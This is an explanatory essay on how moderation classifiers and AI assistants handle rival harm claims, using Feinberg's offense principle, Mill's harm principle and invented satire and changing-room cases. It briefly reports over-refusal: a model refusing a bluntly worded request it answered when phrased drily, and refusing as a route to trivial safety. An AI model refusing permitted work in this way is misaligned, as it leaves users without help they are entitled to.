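# How AI systems should weigh offense claims when opposing groups both invoke harm

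## What an AI system decides when two groups both claim harm

Content moderation systems and AI assistants both make decisions about speech that some people find hurtful. Moderation systems decide what happens to posts on platforms such as Facebook, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decide whether and how to write what a user asks for. Many of these decisions involve only one complaint, as when somebody objects to a threat or a slur and nobody makes much of a case for keeping it. The harder ones involve rival harm claims, in which one group says that a piece of speech harms it and another says that suppressing the speech would harm it. Whichever claim the system accepts, the other group says the decision harms it.

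The philosopher Joel Feinberg used "harm" to mean a wrongful setback to a person's interests, and "offense" to mean an unpleasant mental state, such as disgust or hurt, that someone else's conduct wrongfully causes. People in a dispute may call either one "harm", so their use of the word doesn't show which has occurred.

### Two settings

On a large platform, the decision usually starts with a moderation classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or violating under a policy. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta also sometimes attaches a warning to sensitive or misleading content, and it often demotes posts that don't quite meet the standard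 for removal, according to Meta's *Taking action*.

People make fewer of these decisions than they used to. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that large language models had already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted models to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta says that in its tests the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, are more guarded. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the possible gains but warn that AI systems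 still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, which matters a good deal when the disputed speech is a joke.

An assistant writes the disputed text itself, in response to a request. Developers long trained assistants either to comply or to refuse, and the outcome could depend on how the request was worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the drily worded request and refused the blunter one in a single line. Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to train a model to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews a growing line of research with the same aim.

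When speech is disputed, an assistant has roughly four options: write what the user asked for, write it with caveats, offer a substitute, or decline. Offering a substitute is still a partial refusal, because the user does not get what they asked for.

### The satire case and the two-reports case

Two invented cases show how rival harm claims reach each kind of system.

In the satire case, a former member of a religion asks an assistant to write a satire of the doctrines she grew up with. The piece would not name any private person or call for anyone's exclusion. Believers say that such satire harms them because it holds what they consider sacred up to contempt and encourages contempt for them too. Former members say that a refusal harms them because mockery is one of the ways they deal with a past they did not choose, and refusing to help treats their criticism as a kind of abuse.

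In the two-reports case, two users of a platform disagree about single-sex spaces. One posts that women's changing rooms should admit people by sex, and that letting trans women in puts women at risk (the by-sex post). The other posts that they should admit people by gender identity, and that keeping trans women out puts trans women at risk (the by-identity post). Neither post contains a threat or a slur. Each user reports the other's post, saying that it makes people like them unsafe.

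The cases differ in who is present. Both sides of the changing-room dispute have each filed a report, and both posts are already public. In the satire case, only the former member is in the conversation. No believer has complained about the text, which does not exist yet and which the former member may never show to anyone.

### How a system learns where to draw the line

Developers set a system's limits in several ways, and most systems combine more than one.

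In the oldest method of training classifiers, a company pays raters to mark thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the examples marked unsafe have in common. If raters marked jokes about one religion as violating more often than similar jokes about another, the classifier would learn that difference, even though nothing in the policy called for it. Correcting it is slow because changing the policy requires retraining and good labels are scarce. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that Meta's expert reviewers train for about two months to reach the required standard and then produce several hundred labels a week.

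A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy and a post as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so an operator can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every post takes a lot of time and computing power. The approach also still relies on human interpretation of the policy, because OpenAI trained the internal tool behind it by rewarding it for matching the verdicts of human experts.

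Assistants learn mostly from examples of good answers and from scores. In preference training, the developer has the model produce answers, has people or another model score them, and adjusts the model toward the answers that score well. Yuan and colleagues' method shows both stages. First a reasoning model answers sensitive requests with the relevant policy in front of it. OpenAI trains on those answers with the policy text taken out, which teaches the model to recall the policy unprompted. Then comes the scoring. Each answer gets a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, for how well it keeps to the policy, and a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

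*r* = *h* × *s*

A refusal can get a decent *h* if it explains itself and offers something useful. In the satire case, to use invented numbers, the full satire might score 0.9 for helpfulness, while a courteous refusal with alternatives might score 0.5 for helpfulness and a perfect 1 for safety. If the policy makes the satire a borderline violation, with a safety score of 0.5, its combined score is 0.45 against the refusal's 0.5, so training pushes the model toward refusing. If the satire's safety score is 0.8, its combined score rises to 0.72 and the model learns to write it. The two responses tie when the satire's safety score is about 0.56. The outcome of the dispute between believers and former members therefore depends on whoever writes the policy and grades borderline answers against it.

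The middle option also suits some subjects better than others. Yuan and colleagues designed it largely for requests where danger rises with detail, as in biology or cybersecurity, and there a general answer can be both useful and safe. Reducing detail doesn't work the same way for satire, since a general overview of objections to a doctrine is no substitute for a joke about it.

At a higher level than training methods, public documents state how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, contains a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that developers or users can change (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank those from developers (the businesses that build products on the model), and developers' outrank users'. For example, if a user asks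 the model to roast him, the request generally prevails over a lower-ranking default against abuse. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

The roast is easy because the person who asks for the mockery is also its target. In the satire case, the targets are absent believers, who cannot instruct the model and have no place in the ranking. Their interests count only to the extent that OpenAI or a developer has written a rule protecting them, or the model gives them weight under a general aim such as minimizing harm.

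Developers can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses one to ask the model to treat political topics even-handedly. It separately trains Claude toward written character traits, including respect for traditional values alongside more progressive views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls the system prompt an imperfect method that can still make a substantial difference. Businesses that build on Claude can set it up to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so the same model might write the satire in one product and decline it in another.

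None of these methods guarantees the intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec, can accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation.

### Who bears the cost of each decision

Even options that seem to take no side, such as declining the request, removing both posts, or leaving everything alone, harm someone if we take both groups' complaints at face value. On that same assumption, the table lists the main options in both cases and the people each one harms.

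| Case | Decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | Write it | Believers who come across it |
| Satire | Write it with caveats | Believers, still; also the former member, whose satire now comes with a lecture |
| Satire | Offer a substitute, such as a sober summary of criticisms | The former member, who does not get satire; perhaps believers who object to the criticisms too |
| Satire | Refuse | The former member, and others who would ask for the same thing |
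| Two reports | Keep both posts | People on each side who feel less safe because of the other side's post |
| Two reports | Demote both or add warnings | Both authors, who lose reach or standing; also readers who still see the posts and feel less safe |
| Two reports | Remove the by-sex post only | Its author, those who share the view, and readers who wanted to hear it |
| Two reports | Remove the by-identity post only | Its author, those who share the view, and readers who wanted to hear it |
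| Two reports | Remove both posts | Both authors, and anyone trying to follow the argument |

Every option affects somebody, including inaction, since a platform that ignores both reports has in effect chosen to keep both posts. AI developers have made a similar point about refusals. OpenAI's February 2025 version of the Model Spec, quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, said that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Anthropic likewise says that a model can unfairly favor certain views by refusing to engage with some arguments.

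The options may not be equally bad, because the costs in the table differ in size and in kind, and some may turn out to be offense rather than harm. Some costs are also easier to notice than others. The former member knows at once that the assistant has turned her down, while believers may never learn that the satire exists, or may come across it months later without knowing where it came from. A company that relies only on complaints will therefore hear more about the costs that are easier to notice.

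### Kinds of error

A system makes a false positive error when it removes or refuses speech that its rules permit, and a false negative error when it allows speech that its rules forbid. These errors trade off against each other. A classifier typically gives each post a score, and the operator picks the score at which removal begins. A lower cut-off catches more violating posts but also removes more innocent ones. At the extreme, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the announcement that accompanied Yuan and colleagues' paper, notes that an assistant can be safe by refusing everything, but it would then be of no use to anyone.

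Meta publishes figures on both errors. For wrongful blocking it reports precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, according to Meta's definition as quoted by Social Media Today. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta also gives a more flattering figure: in the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Both figures can be true because the platforms remove under 1 percent of what people post. However, people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and a 0.1 percent error rate would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items.

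To measure how much harmful content it wrongly leaves up, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content that breaks its rules. The estimate depends on how reviewers label a sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

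Neither figure measures uneven blocking, the fault that matters most when two groups are in conflict. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts about single-sex spaces with 91 percent precision, so 90 removals are mistakes, and both sides wrote the same number of permissible posts. The mistakes might fall 45 on each side, or 80 on one side and 10 on the other, and precision would be 91 percent either way. Finding the difference requires comparing the two sides, so auditors swap the group or the viewpoint in a request and check whether the answer changes.

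An assistant can treat groups unevenly without making a mistake in any single case. If satire of doctrine is borderline, a developer could defend either writing it or declining it. An assistant that writes it about one religion and declines it about another has made two defensible decisions, but it has treated the two sets of believers, and the two sets of former members, differently. The reward in Yuan and colleagues' method would not catch this, because it scores each answer against its own request and never compares it with the answer to a mirror-image request. Even treatment is not enough either, because an assistant that refuses to satirize any religion treats them all the same but is wrong every time if its rules permit satire.

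All of these measures are relative to a platform's existing rules. Meta, for example, counts a removal as correct if it follows Meta's policies. A platform whose rules banned the by-sex post and permitted the by-identity post, or the reverse, would be taking a side even if it enforced those rules without error and reported 100 percent precision.

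## The difference between harm and offense, and Feinberg's test

The best-known account of what could justify a rule against one side's speech comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power against a person's will only "to prevent harm to others". Under this harm principle, society may not coerce people for their own good, because they behave immorally, or because others find their conduct distasteful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the state may stop a man from beating up his neighbor, but it may not stop him from smashing his own belongings merely because someone else finds it unpleasant to know about.

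In a passage quoted in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Mill wrote that conduct must damage other people's interests before we may discuss whether interfering with it would promote the general welfare. Harm alone therefore does not justify interference. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, likewise reads the harm principle as permitting interference but never requiring it.

Mill did not define harm, however, and everything in the principle depends on that word.

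### What counts as harm

Harm in Feinberg's sense requires both a setback to an interest and a wrong. An interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as her health, savings or reputation. A tennis professional who loses a final suffers a setback, but her opponent did not wrong her by winning. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) gives an example of a wrong that leaves the victim no worse off, in which a thief takes an old shirt that its owner had forgotten about and would have thrown away. Misfortune is not harm in this sense either, because, as Feinberg put it in an essay on the subject, only people can invade an interest, even though bad luck can defeat one.

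The states Feinberg counted as offense include disgust, hurt, shame, anxiety, humiliation and anger, according to *A Critique of the Independence of the 'Offense Principle'* (2020). These states pass and, Feinberg wrote, leave us "as whole and undamaged as we were before."

Suppose a novelist reads a cruel review of her book. She is miserable for an evening, perhaps a week, but she still has her contract, her readers and her ability to write. Now suppose the reviewer falsely accuses her of plagiarism and her publisher drops her. She may feel no worse than she did about the cruel review, but she has lost her contract, and it will still be gone when the feeling fades. The first review may not even count as offense in Feinberg's sense, since critics do no wrong by disliking a novel.

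Harm can also occur without hurt feelings. If an employer throws out a man's application because of his religion and he never learns why, the employer has harmed him even though he feels nothing. Offense, by contrast, has to be felt, a distinction that Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, takes from the legal philosopher Douglas Husak. So the strength of a complaint is a poor guide to whether someone has been harmed or offended. A believer who reads the former member's satire may be furious, but on Feinberg's definitions she is at most offended, because the next morning she still has the same job, friends and place of worship.

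### When distress becomes harm

Feinberg accepted that offense can sometimes amount to harm. In a passage quoted in *No Offense! On the Offense Principle and Some New Challenges* (Petersen, 2016), he conceded that unpleasant experiences can interfere with a person's interests if they are intense or prolonged enough, keep recurring, or come at a particularly bad moment. For example, a student who opens a vicious message an hour before a final exam may do worse on it.

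Distress is most clearly a harm when it causes lasting psychological injury. In 1897, in *Wilkinson v. Downton*, an English court awarded damages to a woman who fell seriously ill after a practical joker told her that her husband had been badly hurt in an accident. The law professor Louis Schwartz argued that shock and dismay are themselves psychological harm, so a man who exposes himself on a bus harms everyone who sees him. Simester and von Hirsch think this goes too far, because the ordinary passenger may be disgusted but can still think and judge as well as before. They reserve the term "psychological harm" for something more like an impairment, such as the mental breakdowns or illnesses related to high blood pressure that some victims of racism suffer.

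Threats do much of their damage through what people give up to protect themselves. Simester and von Hirsch note that the prospect of burglary leads people to buy alarms and insurance and to avoid long holidays, even if no burglar ever comes. Similarly, a woman who receives a credible threat may change her route home or stop speaking in public, and she bears that loss whether or not the sender meant the threat. But if a man fences his garden and stays indoors because he can't stand seeing a neighbor walk her dog past, his losses are real, but the neighbor has not harmed him, because she did nothing wrong. If such losses were enough to show harm, people could turn any dislike into harm by going to enough trouble to avoid what they dislike.

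Targeted harassment is repeated and takes away some of the target's options. One insult in a comment thread is offensive, but two hundred sent to one person over a month may drive her off the platform where she finds work.

Speech can also harm people through its effect on third parties. Racist speech, for example, may make employers or voters take members of a group less seriously, and the philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a related argument about dignity. But Simester and von Hirsch are wary of blaming a speaker for what other people later decide to do. They think this is fair only if the speaker's own act already wrongs somebody, as a racial insult does.

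That caution applies to the claims of danger in the two-reports case. If somebody adopted the changing-room rule that one of the posts argues for, and an attacker then exploited it, the injury would result from the choices of at least two people other than the poster. Neither post threatens or insults anyone, so its direct effect on a worried reader looks like offense at most. The answer would change if one user found out where the other swims and posted the times.

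### The bus ride

Under Mill's principle, distress that falls short of harm is never a reason for a prohibition. Feinberg thought this too strict. In *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, he added the offense principle, which holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably prevent serious offense to other people and no less burdensome method would be equally effective. Other reasons can still outweigh this one.

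Feinberg used an imaginary bus ride to persuade readers that Mill had left something out. You are on your way to an important appointment and will miss it if you get off. Other passengers then do appalling things, in thirty-one stories that fall into six groups, as Brubaker recounts in his 1986 review of *Offense to Others*. One passenger scrapes his fingernails across a slate, others eat excrement, and mourners laugh as they smash the face of a corpse. Ten of the stories concern embarrassment and shame, and most of those are about sex. In a story close to the satire case, a passenger wears a T-shirt with a cartoon of Christ on the cross and the words "Hang in there, baby!" Nobody touches you or takes anything from you, and you get off uninjured. Feinberg still expected most readers to conclude that the law should be able to stop at least some of this conduct.

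He explained that reaction by comparing offense to a nuisance, such as a stench or a piercing noise. In Simpson's account of the argument, a nuisance may leave a person's interests intact, but it takes over her attention, "forcing one to relinquish control of one's inner state". This restricts her liberty, so liberals have some reason to care about it. A ban also restricts liberty, so lawmakers have to weigh one restriction against the other. Some liberals, including Mill and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, do not accept offense as a separate ground for coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

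### The balancing test

Feinberg took his test from nuisance lawsuits between neighbors. Under it, the legislator weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct.

Seriousness depends first on magnitude, meaning how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how many people would share it. In an earlier version of the theory, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), Feinberg required the conduct to upset almost anyone picked at random from the whole nation, whatever their sect, race, age or sex. His later test treats how widely people share the reaction as a matter of degree.

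Feinberg's test also discounts abnormal sensitivity. In a line that Cohen quotes, Feinberg wrote that someone who "can be blown over by a sneeze" cannot demand that the government suspend everyone else's normally harmless activities. That line was about harm, but he applied the same idea to offense. Something that would bother only a person with very unusual sensibilities counts as only slightly offensive.

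The next factor in Feinberg's test is how easily people can avoid the offense. When a naked passenger sits down near the front of the bus, the others can escape the sight only by getting off, which is too much to ask of them. But books sit closed on the shelf, Feinberg observed, and a reader who opens one by mistake can shut it again.

An offense is also less serious when the offended person consented to the risk of it. Someone who buys a ticket to an adult cinema out of curiosity has little to complain about.

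Feinberg deliberately left out of his test whether offended people have good reason to feel as they do. He thought people can rarely explain their disgust, and that when they try, they mostly appeal to convention. This omission is attractive in a religious dispute because nobody has to rule on whether the thing mocked is really sacred.

On the other side, the legislator asks how important the conduct is to the person doing it. The more central it is to her way of life, the stronger her claim. The conduct may also have social value, and the legislator gives free expression special weight. Feinberg followed Mill in holding that the open expression of opinion is generally useful to society, and this counts in a speaker's favor even if her own opinion is worthless.

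Avoidability concerns whether the audience could easily avoid the conduct, and alternative opportunities concern whether the actor could easily do it elsewhere. The couple having sex on the bus could do it at home, which makes a ban easier to justify. Malice counts against the actor because doing something in order to upset people is less reasonable than doing it for its own sake and upsetting them as a side effect. Locality covers the character of the place, since nudity that alarms passengers on a bus is unremarkable on a nudist beach.

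Feinberg offered no formula for weighing these factors, but he started from a presumption in favor of liberty, so an offense must be both great and widespread to justify a ban. He also wanted any punishment for mere offense to be light, something like a parking ticket, according to Pomona College's lecture notes, *Feinberg on Offense*.

### The satire case under the test

The table applies each of Feinberg's factors to the satire case, assuming the former member has said nothing about publishing the text.

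| Factor | In the satire case | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Devout readers may feel it very strongly | Believers |
| Duration | The time it takes to read, and any brooding afterwards | Believers, a little |
| Extent | Many believers, but few people outside the religion | Mostly the former member |
| Avoidability | Believers never see a text that stays in a private conversation | The former member |
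| Consent to the risk | Anyone who opens a piece labeled as satire has accepted some risk | The former member |
| Abnormal sensitivity | No discount, since anger at mockery of sacred things is ordinary among believers | Believers |
| Importance to the speaker | High, because it helps her deal with her own upbringing | The former member |
| Social value | Criticism of doctrines that shape many lives | The former member |
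| Free expression | It expresses an opinion about religion | The former member |
| Alternative opportunities | She could write a sober essay, although that would not be satire | Believers, a little |
| Malice | None that anyone can see | The former member |
| Locality | A private chat, where nobody else is present | The former member |

On these facts, Feinberg's test clearly favors the former member. Even if we assume the mockery would offend believers as intensely as possible, they are not there to experience it, and the former member has a strong case on nearly every other factor.

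The result could reverse depending mostly on what she does with the text. If she publishes it on her own blog under a clear title, believers can still avoid it, and those who click have largely chosen to read it. If she reads it through a loudspeaker outside a place of worship on a holy day, they cannot avoid it, the location makes the offense much worse, and it starts to look as though she wants to hurt them. If she sends it to a devout aunt every morning for a month, she is harassing her aunt. The text could be identical in all three cases. An assistant sees only the text and whatever the user tells it about her plans, so it often lacks the facts that matter most under Feinberg's test.

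Under the extent factor, mockery of a religion that most of the country follows counts as more serious than equally harsh mockery of a small sect, because it upsets more people. Yet many people would expect the small sect to need more protection.

### Profound offense

In most of the bus stories, people are offended by something they witness. But some acts, such as desecrating a religious icon or mutilating a corpse, upset people even if they only hear about them. Feinberg called this profound offense, which goes deeper than annoyance. Brubaker explains that people who hear about a desecration are bothered because they think it is wrong, whereas a passenger thinks a loud radio is wrong because it bothers her.

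The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart warned that if bare-knowledge offense counted in full, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minds. The balancing test does not completely remove this danger. Simester and von Hirsch point out that Feinberg admitted the balance could tip against private conduct if enough people were upset by the mere thought of it.

Feinberg's main defense was a dilemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes. A believer might learn that a stranger has a satire of her religion saved on a laptop. If she will never read it, why does she want it stopped?

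She might answer that the thought of it makes her miserable. She would then be relying on the offense principle, so she would also have to accept the other factors it weighs. Nobody has forced the satire on her, and it means a good deal to the person who has it.

She might answer instead that mocking God is wrong whether or not it makes her miserable. This is probably closer to what she thinks, because she would presumably still object if a pill took the distress away. But then she is relying on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct for being immoral even if it neither harms nor offends anyone. Liberals like Mill and Feinberg reject that view.

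Either way, she has not shown that the laptop's owner violated any of her rights. This is why Feinberg doubted that bare-knowledge offense gives anyone a personal grievance. He expected people's fervor to leak away like air from a "punctured inner tube" once they saw this. Mill had also denied that a believer's outrage at an opinion is on a par with the holder's own feeling for it.

Feinberg allowed exceptions. A widow who learns that researchers are smashing her dead husband's face in an experiment has a personal complaint, even if she never sees it happen. People also have a complaint if somebody advertises offensive conduct on a neon sign, because they can't avoid seeing the sign.

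Brubaker was unconvinced, and he has a point. The argument works on readers who are already liberals, but a reader who thinks the law should address desecration learns only that liberals refuse to count his reason, and he may decide that this is a flaw in liberalism. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking profound offence seriously*, also wants liberals to give profound offense more attention, and observes that they are much less comfortable limiting speech than action. More narrowly, Feinberg's dilemma does show that a believer who objects to a text she will never encounter is making a claim about right and wrong, not about harm to herself.

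### Does offense collapse into harm?

Petersen argues that there should be no separate offense principle, because offense is a kind of harm on most theories of well-being. If harm is a setback to a person's interests, and her interests are whatever makes her life go well, we cannot say what harms her until we know what makes a life go well.

If well-being consists of pleasant experiences and the absence of unpleasant ones, offense makes a person's life go worse because it is unpleasant, and it harms her if somebody wrongfully caused it. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, offense still makes her life go worse, because people dislike being offended and want it to stop. The remaining possibility is an objective list, on which certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Offense would then fall outside harm only if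 the list left out both feeling well and being free of distress, and Petersen finds such a list implausible.

Feinberg replies that a person's basic interests are objective and concern the things in which she has a lasting stake. An hour of disgust is unpleasant, but it leaves her health, work and friendships as they were. This reply depends on his view of interests, though, and philosophers have not settled which theory of well-being is right.

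A second reply is that the merger would change less than it seems to, because most of Feinberg's distinction would remain within the harm principle. In 1973 Feinberg himself called offense a kind of harm, but one so trivial that it could never outweigh the harm done by coercion. If we accept Petersen's argument, we still have to separate large harms from small ones and lasting harms from brief ones. We also have to ask whether people could avoid the harm, which matters for an offensive display but not for an assault. Simester and von Hirsch point out that muggings on 15th Street can't be defended on the ground that people can walk down 14th Street instead.

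If Petersen's objection is right, neither a moderator nor the person complaining can settle a complaint just by labeling it offense or harm. Both would have to say how large the setback is and how long it lasts.

### Does offense need a wrong of its own?

Simester and von Hirsch object, on different grounds, that Feinberg lets in too much, because his account allows almost any dislike to be weighed. In their example, a stranger who wears a garish Day-Glo orange tie has not acted offensively, however much you hate it. You need a further reason to call his conduct offensive, such as that the two of you are stuck on a submarine for three months, or that he wore orange to an Irish society's ball on St. Patrick's Day to insult the guests.

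So before weighing anything, they require a wrong that does not depend on the reaction. Insult is one, because people have a claim not to be treated with deliberate contempt. Forcing one's intimate life on strangers is another. The reaction then matters much less to whether the conduct is offensive. For example, a racial slur is still offensive if the man it targets laughs it off.

The difference shows in their example of an interracial couple holding hands in a park, in a place where convention forbids it. Feinberg's test gives the crowd's outrage some weight, and we have to trust that the couple's interests will outweigh it, whereas their test gives it no weight because the couple wrongs nobody. They similarly worry that Feinberg's test could support a ban on begging if enough people became sufficiently irritated by beggars, even though the beggars have no other way to live.

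Petersen replies that Simester and von Hirsch have misread Feinberg, who says more than once that the offended state must be wrongfully caused. But Feinberg also wrote that producing such a state without justification or excuse always involves a wrong. If the balancing test decides whether the conduct was justified, the wrongfulness requirement adds little to the weighing. Simester and von Hirsch seem to have the stronger argument.

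The drawback of their approach is that somebody must judge which reasons for taking offense are good ones, and in many disputes the two sides disagree about exactly that. They accept that such judgments will be contentious. But their approach has a practical advantage for an assistant, which can't observe how future readers will react but can examine a draft for contempt. In the satire case, a joke about the logic of a doctrine is different from a joke whose point is that believers are too stupid to be trusted with a vote. Believers may answer that ridicule of their prophet is ridicule of them. That is an argument about what the text means, and people can discuss it line by line without measuring anyone's pain.

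In the same article, Simester and von Hirsch also question whether the law needs a separate offense principle. They suspect that whenever offensive conduct deserves a criminal penalty, it also causes harm, at least indirectly. One couple having sex on the bus does not harm Feinberg's passengers, but if it happened regularly, people would stop taking the bus and lose something they need. They tentatively defend keeping the principle because offensive conduct communicates something. Banning it silences somebody and sometimes condemns a way of life, so the law should demand more before it acts. On their view, criminalizing offensive conduct would require a wrong, probably some harm as well, and enough of both to outweigh the case for free expression and for expecting people to tolerate a fair amount of offense.

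### Does responding to offense produce more of it?

Simpson accepts that offense can restrict liberty but still opposes regulating it. He separates raw offense, an immediate jolt, from processed offense, which depends on what a person takes the event to mean. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals feels much the same jolt whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose clothing has slipped, but she is much more likely to stay upset if he is a flasher.

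Simpson argues that how people process the jolt depends partly on what they learn from their society about it. From a law against offensive conduct, they learn that their feelings are important enough for the state to act on, so more jolts become grievances. Regulation could then increase the offense it was meant to reduce. Simpson admits that his claim is partly empirical and that he has no data for it. It is plausible for religious satire, where nearly all of the offense comes from interpretation, but much less so for pictures of gore. An assistant that tells every user that satire harms believers may have a similar effect on a smaller scale, although a chatbot's opinion carries less authority than a statute.

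### From punishing speech to declining to write it

Feinberg designed his test for legislators deciding whether to make something a crime. An assistant that declines a request for satire imposes no criminal penalty, so several parts of the test give different results when applied to it.

Most importantly, the presumption in favor of liberty is weaker when a company declines a request than when the state prosecutes someone. *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (Feinberg, 1987) describes criminal law as a "moral machine" that stamps a stigma on the people it convicts. Simester and von Hirsch add that a conviction condemns the speaker on behalf of the whole community. The former member whose request is declined loses some time and a draft. A company can therefore reasonably decline things that it would be outrageous to prosecute. But a refusal that comes with a lecture about respecting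 other people's faith carries a little of the stigma that a plain refusal would avoid.

A private company also has a claim over its own product. Cohen argues that owners may refuse to host speech they dislike. For example, a homeowner can ask a guest to stop talking or leave. He says private colleges have the same authority but would be very unwise to use it, because colleges exist for open inquiry. The comparison suggests that the right policy depends on what the assistant is for. A homework helper for ten-year-olds can decline requests for religious satire without much loss, but a general writing tool that does so fails at part of its job.

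How much damage a refusal does also depends on the alternatives. The former member can write the piece herself or try another assistant, and while that remains easy, one company's refusal does her little damage. If all the major assistants follow the same rule, the refusal is harder to see as one owner's preference. Mill would have noticed this, since he objected to many kinds of social pressure as well as to legal force.

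Feinberg's legislator knows what the conduct is and roughly who has to witness it, but an assistant has to guess, because it judges a text before anyone has used it. It should not assume the worst case, since a text that could be shouted outside a place of worship is usually read only by a few people who wanted to read it. The user is mainly responsible for what she later does with the text. But the assistant helped to make it, which weakens the excuse that somebody else made the final choice. It has no such excuse if the user has told it that she wants something to send to her aunt every morning.

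In one respect, the assistant has an easier task than the legislator. Criminal laws have to be general, so they cover harmless cases along with the bad ones. An assistant deals with one request at a time, so it can write the satire and leave out a line that demeans believers as people.

Removing a post is more severe than refusing to draft one, but less severe than a punishment. In the two-reports case, the authors have already spoken, and a removal takes their words away from readers who may have wanted them. The platform may also record the removal against the author. The company cannot fine or imprison anybody, but it needs a better reason to take a post down than an assistant needs to decline a draft.

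## Comparing the distress of two opposed groups

Feinberg's test weighs one group's offense against another person's conduct. When two groups make rival harm claims, both are distressed. Sparing the group that would suffer more requires comparing their distress, which is harder than it seems, partly because of how people come to describe their distress as harm.

### Why more things count as harm

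In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual widening of psychology's negative concepts "concept creep". *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (Haidt, 2016) reprints long extracts from Haslam's article, which follows six concepts through the research literature: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Haslam found that the concepts had spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases, and vertically, to milder ones.

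The concept of bullying shows both horizontal and vertical creep. In the 1970s the researcher Dan Olweus used the word for aggression toward a child that was intentional, repeated and committed by someone more powerful. Later researchers extended it to offices and the internet, which is horizontal creep. Some also dropped the requirements of repetition and intent, which is vertical creep. Some argued that the victim's judgment of whether bullying had occurred should take precedence over everyone else's.

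This last change matters most here because it lets two opposed groups both establish that the same post harmed them. If feeling harmed is enough to establish harm, no one could show from the post that either group is mistaken.

Haslam made his case by reading definitions and diagnostic manuals, and other researchers have since tried to measure the change. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, a 2021 review from Haslam's group, describes a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. Words such as "bullying", "harassment" and "trauma" became more frequent, and some of the concepts broadened. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) measures breadth by using a language model to compare the sentences in which a word appears. The less alike the sentences are, the broader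 the word's meaning.

The evidence for vertical creep is weaker. Researchers have tested for it by checking whether a word now appears alongside less emotionally intense words than it used to, and Baes and colleagues report mixed findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. The 2021 review also cites a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. The meta-analysis found no general loosening of the criteria, although some diagnoses, such as autism, did expand. The popular complaint that people now call every trivial thing a harm is a claim about vertical creep, so we should be careful with it.

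One possible cause of the widening is that serious cases have become rarer. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports an experiment in which participants who saw fewer clear symptoms of mental illness began to count symptoms they would otherwise have excluded, though the effects were small. If something similar happens in moderation, a platform that removes threats and slurs may receive more complaints about milder posts, even though its users see less abuse.

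Haidt thinks concepts creep mainly to the political left. Harper, Purser and Baguley, in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, suspected this was because researchers had mostly studied concepts the left cares about. They asked 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021 to rate, from 0 to 100, how well examples fitted a concept. Prejudice, bullying and trauma represented the left's concerns, while sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility represented the right's.

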